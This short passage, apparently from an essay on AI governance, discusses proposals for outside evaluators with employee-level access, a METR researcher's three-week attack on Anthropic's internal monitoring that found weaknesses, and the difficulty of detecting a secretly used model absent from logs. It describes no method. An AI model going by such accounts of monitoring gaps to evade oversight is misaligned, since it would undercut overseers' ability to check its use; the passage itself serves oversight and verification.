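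Amodei wants the law to require outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a step he first proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Some evidence suggests that such access is useful. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses that a written summary from the company could not have revealed.

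A promise that nobody is using a model is the hardest to verify. Evaluators can check the logs of a model they know about, but a secret model may not appear in the logs they see. To find it, they would have to account for all of the company's computing power or hear about the model from an employee.
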